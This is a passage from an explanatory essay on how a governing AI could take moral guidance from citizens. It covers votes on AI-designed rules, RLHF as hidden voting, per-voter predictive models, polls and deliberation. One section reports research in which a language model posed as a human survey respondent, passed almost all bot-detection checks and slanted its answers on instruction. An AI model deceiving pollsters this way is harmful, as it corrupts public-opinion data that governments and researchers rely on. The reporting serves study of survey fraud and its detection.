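| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the rich player gets back less than the five coins she put in. If a rule returns too little to her, she may stop contributing, which leaves less for everyone.

Training the AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so the team used roughly 4,000 records of earlier play to train neural networks to imitate human players. In those earlier games, people's votes had depended most on how much a rule paid them relative to the coins they started with, so the simulated players voted on that basis too. Another network then tried different ways of dividing the fund and was rewarded for winning simulated votes, so human votes shaped the resulting rule only indirectly.

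New human players then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

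The referees were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when the starting coins were most unequal. In that case it won 47.4% of the votes, which was not reliably different from half.

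When starting coins were unequal, the rule trained on self-interested players paid mainly the three poorer players, so the rich player soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. A planner that treats citizens as perfectly rational may therefore misjudge them. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) mentions a similar problem in an earlier study that used only simulated workers, where an AI planner taxed some lower incomes at up to 80%. The paper also describes a newer version of the voting method that starts with a random rule and improves it over about seven cycles of human votes and retraining, so researchers no longer have to choose rival rules for the training.

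It is less clear that the votes expressed moral expectations. Players chose the rule they wanted to earn money under, and mostly favoured the one that had paid them better. That is a personal preference, like a Boston parent's answer about which start time suits her. *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Saetra et al., 2022) describes the method as essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning, which seems fair.

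The game also leaves out much of what makes a public decision difficult. The players were strangers from the United Kingdom and the United States who spent about half an hour on it and earned up to £8. They could try both rules without lasting harm. A city could test two housing rules in different districts, but a family that lost its flat under one of them could suffer for years. The ballot was also unusual in that a rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that if a real government trained an AI on citizens' behaviour, people who knew this might behave differently to sway the result. They add that voting alone leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

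Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to develop policies, which elected officials would then decide whether to implement. They say their results do not support government by AI.

### Hidden votes in the training of chatbots

AI developers already combine many people's judgements, though they seldom call it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If the raters disagree about values, these scores determine which answers the language model learns to give.

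*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines people's preferences. With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, standard RLHF ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. It also shares Borda's problem with near-duplicates, which appeared with the residence criterion in the housing city. Adding several paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others.

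Real reward models cannot score every answer freely, because they have to generalise to answers that nobody has rated. Theorists have proved that, as a result, a model can score one answer higher even when every rater prefers the other. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

If preferences form a cycle, one remedy is a maximal lottery, which picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average. For the three blocs in the housing city, each criterion would get a one-in-three chance. A chatbot can vary its answers this way without much harm, but a housing office that did so would treat two families in the same position differently.

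Other researchers want developers to choose the voting rule deliberately. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) construct training objectives that match different classical rules. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is about making such training satisfy conditions like those in voting theory. But voting theorems may not carry over unchanged. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats a warning by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that RLHF differs from an election, partly because a model in use may face situations unlike those in its training data.

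Raters can act strategically when they train an AI, just as voters can in an election. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines two training methods designed for raters with diverse preferences and finds that raters can manipulate both. Under one method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost worthless in the worst case, even with plenty of data.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the housing problem. It assumes that each person values an option by adding up its weighted features, which is how the housing AI scores applicants. One of its procedures settles each choice between two options by a vote. Suppose a third of residents support each of the city's original three sets of weights, and a flat could go to the woman on dialysis or the couple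 with three children. Two of the three sets favour the couple, so the couple would get the flat. Another procedure draws a resident at random and applies that resident's weights, which would give the woman a one-in-three chance.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that neither procedure gives anyone a reason to misstate their weights. The proof covers separate choices between two options. With three candidates for one flat, majority votes between pairs of them could again produce a cycle.

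They also calculate how to achieve the greatest total benefit while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, such as what they would get if the machine tossed a coin. The calculation gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below this floor. The researchers tested this on choices real people had made about kidney patients, food donations, dilemmas for self-driving cars and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot answers did worse than under a coin toss, whether the system maximised total benefit, used RLHF or used the random draw. Floors removed the worst losses but lowered the average benefit.

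In the kidney and food examples, people mostly agreed on which features should count in someone's favour but differed over how much. Housing may be similar, since hardly anyone thinks a medical emergency should count against an applicant. If so, people would give up less by compromising. But the participants were answering surveys about hypothetical allocations, and the researchers calculated the benefits from their answers rather than observing them. The researchers also leave open who should set the floors. In the housing example, the city council could set them, or residents could hold another vote.

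## Could a computer model of each citizen vote for them?

A governing AI would make far more decisions than people could vote on. Residents of the housing city might manage to vote on three weights every few years, but the same AI could also decide which roofs to repair first and which schools get a new teacher, and each kind of decision would need its own weights. Virtual democracy is a proposal for involving citizens in all these decisions without asking them each time. A computer uses each person's past choices to build a model of how she tends to decide, and the model then votes for her on new cases.

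*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes three steps. Voters first choose between pairs of example cases. A computer then fits a model of each voter that can rank cases the voter has never seen. When a real decision comes up, each model ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Unlike standard chatbot training, this method keeps a separate model for each person, which preserves disagreements until the vote.

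### How a model learns to vote

The simplest model scores options the way the housing AI does, but with one resident's weights. Suppose a resident gives 0.3 to each point of medical need, 0.5 to each overcrowded child and 0.1 to each year of waiting. The woman on dialysis then scores 2.6, the couple with three children 2.1 and the man who has waited eleven years 1.7.

People don't always pick the option they would normally favour, especially when two cases are close. The model therefore treats each choice as partly random:

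probability of choosing X over Z = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50%, 0.5 into 69%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. This resident would choose the woman over the couple about 69% of the time.

In practice, the computer starts with the resident's choices and calculates the weights that make those choices, taken together, as probable as possible. If she keeps choosing families over people with long waits, the weight on children goes up. Doubling all her weights would not change how the model ranks households, but the model would then describe someone who answers more consistently.

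Now suppose three residents hold the city's three original sets of weights. Their models rank the households like this:

| | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Woman | Couple | Man |
| Resident 2 | Couple | Woman | Man |
| Resident 3 | Man | Couple | Woman |

Under the Borda count the couple gets four points, the woman three and the man two, so the couple gets the flat. Counting only first places would have produced a three-way tie.

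### Why Borda count suits unreliable models

The models will get some rankings wrong, so Kahng and colleagues looked for a voting rule that usually gives the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. They assumed a model is more likely to swap two options that a person ranks close together than two she ranks far apart.

Of 100 hypothetical residents, 55 rank the woman first, the couple second and the man third. The other 45 rank the couple first, the man second and the woman third. In a vote between the woman and the couple, the woman wins by 55 to 45. Suppose the residents' models reverse the order of adjacent options one time in five, and of options two places apart about one time in twelve. About 11 of the 55 models will wrongly put the couple ahead of the woman, but only about 4 of the 45 will make the opposite mistake. The couple now wins by 52 to 48, although no resident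 has changed their ranking.

The Borda count is less sensitive to prediction errors. The couple gets 145 points, the woman 110 and the man 45 on the true rankings. They get about 132, 107 and 61 on the predicted rankings, so the order stays the same.

Kahng and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two options' true Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that the models' errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also proved that every rule that follows pairwise majorities can fail as in the example, even when the true majorities are large. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, most of Borda's mistakes involved options with nearly equal scores.

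Borda's stability does not fix its other problems, though. In the example, it reliably gives the flat to the couple, even though most residents would have given it to the woman. It is also as sensitive to added options as it is in ordinary votes.

### A food charity's virtual voters

The most complete trial took place in Pittsburgh, at the charity 412 Food Rescue. Shops and canteens offer it surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive each donation, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day one dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of all donations, largely because dispatchers chose organisations that were convenient or came to mind.

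For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building an algorithm with the charity's stakeholders. Sending a donation to a nearby organisation saves the volunteer a long drive, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so short trips tend to favour recipients who need the food less. The 23 participants were donors, volunteers, and staff of the charity and of the recipient organisations. Nearly all were white. The researchers did not recruit the people who eat the food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them and partly because those people rarely knew how the food reached them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, which in the housing city would be like consulting landlords about what tenants need.

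Participants first spent an hour choosing between pairs of invented recipients. For each recipient, they saw factors such as travel time, local poverty, access to fresh food, the number of clients and the date of the last donation. The researchers had taken these factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders. In a second session, participants wrote their own rule by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the computer could retrain their models.

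To check the results, the researchers had participants judge 50 new pairs. They showed each participant graphs of the learned model and the rule they had written, without saying which was which, and went through every case where the two disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

For the 14 people with complete test results, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average and the handwritten rules 78%. A coin toss would get 50%. Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90%, but the models reached that level for only half of these 14 people, and their accuracy varied widely. One volunteer's learned model predicted just 56% of her choices, while the rule she had written predicted 80%. Another participant chose his own rule over the learned model, although the rule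 predicted his answers less well (76% against 90%). He thought a policy should rest on principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

The models had unequal votes. All but one participant wanted influence to depend on a group's role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three employees took part, each employee's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. People who work with a charity may reasonably defer to those who run it, but if a city weighted votes this way, its housing officials could outvote almost everyone else.

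Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets all) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
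| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer trips. Picking recipients at random, which requires no model of anyone's values, would have spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. But it would not have favoured poorer areas, so the extra food they received seems to reflect what participants wanted. These results come from simulations on past records, so they cannot show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

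Participants said the process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and made them trust both more. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, in some cases because they had found the decisions hard themselves. An employee who had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives saw from their models that many did not. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. Nearly all participants were glad that a human dispatcher would still make the final choice. Residents who merely hear that a model votes for them may feel differently, since the participants had volunteered and spent hours with the researchers.

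### From 23 voters to 1.3 million

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built voter models on a much larger scale, using 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They described each outcome by 23 features, including how many people of various kinds would die and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and learned a separate set of weights for these features for each visitor.

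A car cannot run a million models in an emergency. The researchers therefore averaged everyone's weights into a single set, which the car can apply immediately. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a Borda vote based on the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

These figures measure how much averaging loses, not how well the models predict people. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have decided in those cases. The only check on the learning step used 20 invented voters, whose true weights the researchers knew. The learned models reached the right group decision 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4% with 100. With 30 comparisons but 20 features per option instead of ten, they did so 74.6% of the time. The real visitors had answered about 14 questions each. Noothigattu and colleagues concede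 that this may be too few, though they cite later work that improved predictions by letting the models learn from one another's data.

Averaging also turns virtual democracy back into one formula for everybody, like the one the housing AI started with. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that almost any reasonable voting rule would then select the option with the highest score, so designers no longer have to choose a rule. But averaging is already a way of combining people's views, and it gives more influence to those who answer consistently, because their weights are larger. A housing office doesn't need this shortcut, since it can wait a few minutes for each decision. The food charity's system took about five seconds per donation with its 23 models.

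The driving dilemmas also identified some victims by sex and profession, and the researchers doubt whether a machine should consider such traits. In the housing city, one resident's model might give ethnic origin no weight while other residents' models still counted it. A vote among models can't enforce a prohibition, so the city would have to apply its prohibitions before the vote. Similarly, Noothigattu and colleagues would have their car use the model only if the law did not settle the matter.

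### Language models as stand-ins

A weighted score works when every option has the same few features, but many public decisions involve options that don't, such as cheaper medicines and more renewable energy. Those options can be described in sentences, which a language model can read.

César Hidalgo, who studies collective learning at the University of Toulouse and Corvinus University of Budapest, is one of the researchers developing "augmented democracy", in which software agents help citizens take part in many more decisions. A voter could have her agent support one party's health policy and another's energy policy, instead of having to accept one party's whole programme.

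*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could predict people's choices between policies, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half the participants' choices and on details such as their age, sex, education, location and political views. They then used the models to predict the other half's choices.

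The best language model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4% of the time. The models generally did better than a rule that assumed left-wing participants always want Lula's proposals and conservatives always want Bolsonaro's, so they had learned something about voters beyond party loyalty.

But they had never seen a single choice by the people they were predicting. They worked from a demographic profile, so two people with the same profile would get the same vote. A 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro might well object to a system that votes for him on that basis. The food charity's models at least learned from each person's own answers. (The two accuracy figures are hard to compare, because the questions were so different.)

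All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without one. The sample contained more liberals, but the gaps remained after the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group. Results for men and women varied by model. If a government used such agents, citizens without degrees would more often have their agent vote against their wishes. Gudiño and colleagues expect language models to have particular trouble with groups who write little online, such as remote indigenous communities.

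Predictions for the group as a whole may be more useful, because individual errors partly cancel out. When the researchers took a random sample of the participants and let a language model fill in the missing choices, they estimated the preferences of all 267 more accurately than from the sample alone. The comparison covers only those 267 volunteers, not Brazil as a whole. The result also supports a more modest use, in which a city asks some residents and has a model extend their answers. Errors cancel out only if they differ from person to person, so if a model makes the same mistake about every conservative, asking it about more conservatives will not help.

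The models in this test are old, and newer ones may predict people better. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a chapter based on the study, still uses the same six. Even if newer models do predict better, Gudiño and colleagues warn that whoever controls a language model could manipulate it. One supplier's update could shift the votes of millions of agents overnight. The researchers hope competition will limit this, since citizens could switch suppliers, but citizens would first have to notice the change.

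### Changing one's mind, and agreeing to a policy

Even a model that predicted someone's choices perfectly would leave some problems unsolved. One is that people's moral choices vary from one occasion to the next. A volunteer in Pittsburgh sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, until he wrote his own rule and decided that size should not matter. An employee put travel time first when she compared options, but put poverty and income first when she wrote a rule. She thought the rule was more idealistic but kept the model learned from her comparisons because it fitted the job better.

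Lee and colleagues suspect that writing general rules brings out people's ideals, and that judging concrete cases reminds them of practical constraints. Both kinds of answer seem sincere, so a city's choice of format would partly determine the result. To address this, the Pittsburgh team showed people both models and let them choose. This took each participant four or more hours for a single type of decision. Few residents would spend that long on housing and then again on schools, roads and clinics.

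A model also can't be persuaded. If a doctor tells the city council that mould in overcrowded flats is damaging children's lungs, some councillors may change their minds that evening, but the models will go on voting with last year's weights until residents hear the news and answer new questions. If the cases don't mention mould, the models can't take it into account. Researchers have experimented with language models that respond to one another's arguments, but a change in a model's position doesn't mean that the citizen it represents has changed their mind. Regular retraining would help with slow changes of opinion, and a human who can overrule the vote would help with urgent ones.

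The hardest objection to answer seems to be about consent. A resident may confirm that her model predicted her choice correctly in fifty cases without accepting the combined result of thousands of such choices. The food charity had already had this problem with human dispatchers. They sent each donation somewhere sensible, and only when somebody counted did they learn that 70% of the food was going to a fifth of the organisations, which none of them had planned.

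One response is to have the models judge whole policies instead of single cases. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, treats each country in the Moral Machine data as a voter with 24 learned weights. In one version of its experiments, the modeled country and a proposed policy each choose in 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas, and the result is a record of which policies each country would approve. These approvals are still predictions, and no one in those countries has agreed to the policies.

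A city could ask residents directly whether to let their models decide for them. Lee and colleagues' simulation turned thousands of rankings into a few facts about who gets food and how far it travels. The city in the housing example could similarly run its residents' models on last year's applications and publish how many flats would have gone to families, to sick people and to those who had waited longest. Residents could understand these results and would need to vote only once a year on whether to let the models decide the next year's cases.

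## What can opinion polls tell a governing AI about morals?

If the housing city holds a yearly vote on its AI, most voters might be homeowners who will never apply for a flat. An opinion poll can correct for this because the pollster picks a sample that resembles the whole city. A poll can also cover many questions. In a vote, residents might accept or reject one set of weights, while a thousand people in a poll can give their views on illness, children, waiting time and much else.

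But nobody has to act on a poll. The council can commission one, dislike the result and leave the weights unchanged. Respondents also have little time to think, and often answer within seconds on a subject they had never considered before.

### Forty million decisions about a car without brakes

The Moral Machine, the website whose data Noothigattu and colleagues used for their voter models, is probably the best-known survey of how a machine should treat people. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at more than 2.3 million.

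In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome she prefers. The groups can differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and in whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The website varies these factors at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected visitors' choices, averaged over the others. For example, young characters survived roughly 75% of the time and old ones roughly 25%, a difference of 49 percentage points.

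Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, although Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already rejected any distinction by age. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Almost half a million visitors also gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion. None of these reversed a preference. For instance, both men and women tended to save women.

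Countries differed more, and the 130 with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. People in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young. Those in the Southern cluster had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and fit people. A government that bought an AI trained on worldwide averages could therefore get one that weighs lives differently than its citizens would.

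Visitors from countries with more economic inequality also favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may absorb the inequality around them, or that egalitarian norms may influence both the economy and the answers. If the first explanation is right, a governing AI that copied people's answers would help preserve the inequality that influenced those answers.

An obvious weakness of the sample is that people chose to visit the website. Awad and colleagues think their visitors probably resemble internet users interested in driverless cars. They find it reassuring that the results matched known cultural differences between countries and that an analysis adjusting for demographics supported the results. But they warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

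### Letting people choose equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected to the format rather than the sample. A visitor who thinks a car should ignore sex cannot say so. She has to choose whether the man or the woman dies, and the website records her choice.

They tested this on 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. A second group could also say that cars should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment. Large majorities also chose equal treatment regardless of fitness or social status, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. The main exception was the number of lives, where most people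 still wanted to save the larger group.

People may have liked the third option because it did not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray ran another study in which that option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. This time 92.6% wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status, but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. In a third study, 89.9% preferred to allow a car that considered only things like the number of victims over one that also considered who the victims were.

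In their reply, Awad and colleagues accepted that the method affects the answers, but argued that the new method had its own bias. The same policy sounds kind when described as "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" and monstrous when described as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". For half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study, which had the less flattering wording, than in the first.

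They also published data from sliders that Moral Machine visitors could adjust after finishing their dilemmas. One slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians remained strong. For sex, fitness and social status, equality was the most common answer, although the same people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas.

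The sliders are weaker evidence on age than they seem, because each one started at an estimate based on the user's own forced choices, which may have influenced her final setting. Awad and colleagues found similar results when they counted only people who had moved the relevant slider, but those people had also started from such an estimate. The two research teams largely agree that people do not want cars to choose victims by sex or status. Whether people want cars to favour children seems to depend on how the question is asked.

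Forcing people to choose can create the preference that a poll then measures. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine website made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might show a racial bias even if nobody wanted racist cars on the road. Computer models of voters have the same problem if they learn from forced choices, as the models built on Moral Machine data did. If a poll had a "should not count" option, residents could say what they want the AI to ignore, which they cannot do through pairwise comparisons or exchange rates.

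The extra option can also let people avoid a choice that somebody has to make. A car can ignore sex and still decide by the number of victims. But when the city has one empty flat, "treat the woman on dialysis and the couple with three children equally" doesn't settle who gets it. It could mean drawing lots, or applying the same formula to both, as the AI already does. Paulo and Bigman argue that "equal" treatment has several meanings and propose the concept of impartiality instead. A city could avoid some of the confusion by naming the procedure in the question, so that residents who chose a lottery would know that the woman might not get the flat.

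### What can go wrong with one housing question

Suppose the city asks 1,000 residents, "Should one child in an overcrowded home count for more than five years on the waiting list?" Survey researchers use the term "total survey error" for everything that can make the result differ from what the public thinks. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, uses this framework to judge AI tools too.

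One part of it is sampling error, which arises because the city asks only some of its residents. If the city draws them at random, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share who say yes and *n* is the number of people asked. With 1,000 people and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way, and 95 out of 100 such samples would come that close to the true figure. But if only 50 of the 1,000 are on the waiting list, the margin for them alone is about 14 points. The poll then gives the least precise information about the people with the most to lose, unless the city deliberately interviews more of them.

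The formula for the margin of sampling error assumes a random sample. For 40 million clicks on a website, it gives a margin close to zero, but that margin doesn't measure how the site's visitors differ from everyone else. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes AAPOR's position that reporting a margin of sampling error for a volunteer sample is misleading.

Even a random sample can end up lopsided, because some people don't answer. Pollsters correct this by weighting, which gives more influence to people from groups that are too small in the sample. Imagine that renters make up 40% of the city but only 20% of those who reply:

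| | Share of residents | Share of sample | Weight per person | Say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 40% | 20% | 2 | 70% |
| Owners | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 40% |

Weighting raises the share of respondents who say yes from 46% to 52%. But it relies heavily on a few renters, which reduces the precision to about that of a sample of 800. The margin of error is then about 3.5 points, so the city can't be sure that most residents agree. Weighting also assumes that renters who reply think like renters who don't. If those in the worst flats work nights and never pick up the phone, weighting can't recover their views.

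Wording can matter more than any of this. The city could describe the same rule as putting "a child in an overcrowded home" before "someone who has simply waited longer", or as letting "a family that joined the list last year" overtake "a man who has waited eleven years". Neither description is false, but I would expect the first to win more support. The city could give each version to half the sample and publish both results. If the results were far apart, it would know not to program a precise number based on either one.

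A gap like that can also mean that people formed their opinions on the spot. Few residents have compared overcrowding with years of waiting, but most will pick an answer if an interviewer asks. Awad and colleagues raise this possibility about their own subject, writing that the two methods may reach different parts of a stable set of preferences, or preferences that "have yet to be solidified". A "don't know" option and a second interview some weeks later would help a city tell whether residents' preferences were stable, but would not give residents the information they lacked.

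### What polls ask about AI today

Much international polling measures how people feel about AI in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for instance, includes responses to Ipsos surveys on whether people agree that they have a good understanding of what AI is. Ipsos (2026) found across 32 countries that people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%). A minister might want to know this before announcing an AI housing office, but it does not help anyone set the weights.

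The Global Dialogues, a series run by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, come closer to asking what people think AI ought to do. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants use an AI-supported interface that collects their reasons along with their answers.

One round, reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, asked about AI agents that act on a person's behalf. Nearly half of the participants said AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps, and most held its builders primarily accountable, rather than users or regulators. If people felt the same about a governing AI, they would hold a software company primarily responsible for decisions about their flats, even though they can vote out the council but not the company. But the round asked about agents that serve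 one user, and people might blame the council instead if it had chosen the weights.

Participants also trusted their AI chatbots more than any institution or group in the survey except public research institutions and family doctors, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. But someone can trust a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement without wanting it to decide who gets the tenancy. They can also stop using the chatbot, which an applicant for public housing cannot do with the city's AI.

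The series has also started to ask about distribution. For the eighth round, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries, or about 16 per country, what economic future they wanted from AI, according to its *Built on Shared Knowledge*. It describes the sample for another round as representative and stratified, meaning that it recruits separately from different groups. Even so, with 16 people the margin of error for a single country would be about 25 percentage points at best. The results can show broad tendencies across the world, but a particular government cannot use them as instructions from its public.

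OpenAI has also surveyed people about how its models should behave, but the questions were mainly about behavior in conversation. A city that wanted to know how its housing AI should rank applicants would have to commission its own poll.

### Respondents who are not people

A government could poll the public cheaply by hiring a company that pays people who sign up to answer surveys online. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether a language model could pass as one of these people. His program answered consistently as an invented person with a set age, income, education and politics. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. It could also slant its answers towards a political party when told to.

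Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead. In an unweighted housing poll that split 520 to 480 in favor, 41 fake noes would reverse the result. A landlords' association that wanted a particular rule would have far more reason to cheat in that poll than in an academic survey.

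But Westwood did not enroll his program in a commercial panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey company Prolific, which Rothschild used to advise.

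Prolific also funded a study that looked for chatbots in real surveys, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector. The finding seems plausible for now, but lead author Andrew Gordon would not confidently predict the situation even a couple of months ahead.

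People who cheat may currently be a bigger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who traced many apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the fee. Their answers would be as useless to the housing city as a bot's.

Westwood doubts that harder trick questions would solve the problem, since they would also exclude people with less education or weaker language skills. He wants survey companies to disclose how they verify members, limit how many surveys each member can take and check where members are. He also suggests recruiting people by postal address or interviewing them face to face. AAPOR's *Call for Comments* proposes that researchers report how many responses came from humans and disclose any sample that an AI generated.

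A city often knows where its residents live, so it could draw addresses at random and send each selected person a single-use code. An independent body should probably hold the list that links codes to names, since people waiting for a flat may not criticise the housing office if they think it can identify them.

A resident with a valid code can still ask a chatbot what to say. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of participants on Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Who Answered This Survey?* argues that people who delegate their opinions will disrupt surveys more in the long run than outright fraud will. A resident might use a chatbot only to fix her grammar, or she might let it decide how many years of waiting a child's bedroom is worth. If thousands of residents let the same chatbot decide, the city would mostly be collecting the chatbot's answers. Interviewers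 who visit people at home could prevent this, and a city that revises its weights only every few years might be able to afford them.

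## Does discussion before voting give better instructions?

A resident may answer a pollster honestly without having thought about the question. If she first spent an evening discussing it with a doctor, a housing officer and a few families from the waiting list, she might answer differently. Political scientists call this "deliberation", meaning structured discussion in which people hear reasons and information before they judge.

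Discussion could change what she asks of the housing AI. She might learn what mould does to children's lungs, or meet the people who would lose under the rule she favours. She might also decide that the city had asked the wrong question. A group trying to agree on how many years of waiting should count as much as one overcrowded child could conclude instead that nobody should wait more than ten years, whatever their score, an option that a ballot on the original question would not have offered.

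Public discussion has already changed the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about language models in public debate. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and whether it took account of medical urgency. The change took 20 years and many rounds of consultation with everyone affected. The new algorithm weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups praised it. Nobody can know whether experts working alone would have done worse, but the participants changed what the algorithm was for, which the families in Boston and the pupils in England never managed to do.

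Most attempts to do this faster use one of three formats:

| | Citizens' assembly | Wiki-survey | AI-mediated discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A small group, drawn by lot to resemble the population | Anyone, sometimes thousands of people | Groups of about five in the main experiments |
| How they exchange views | They talk, usually after hearing experts | They write short statements and vote on one another's | They write to an AI, which drafts a joint statement |
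| What they produce | Recommendations | A map of opinion groups and points of agreement | A statement that the group has criticised and ranked |

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that it is hard to include everyone while also giving them an equal voice and having them think carefully. An assembly leaves out almost everyone. A wiki-survey can include many people but gives them little chance to reason together.

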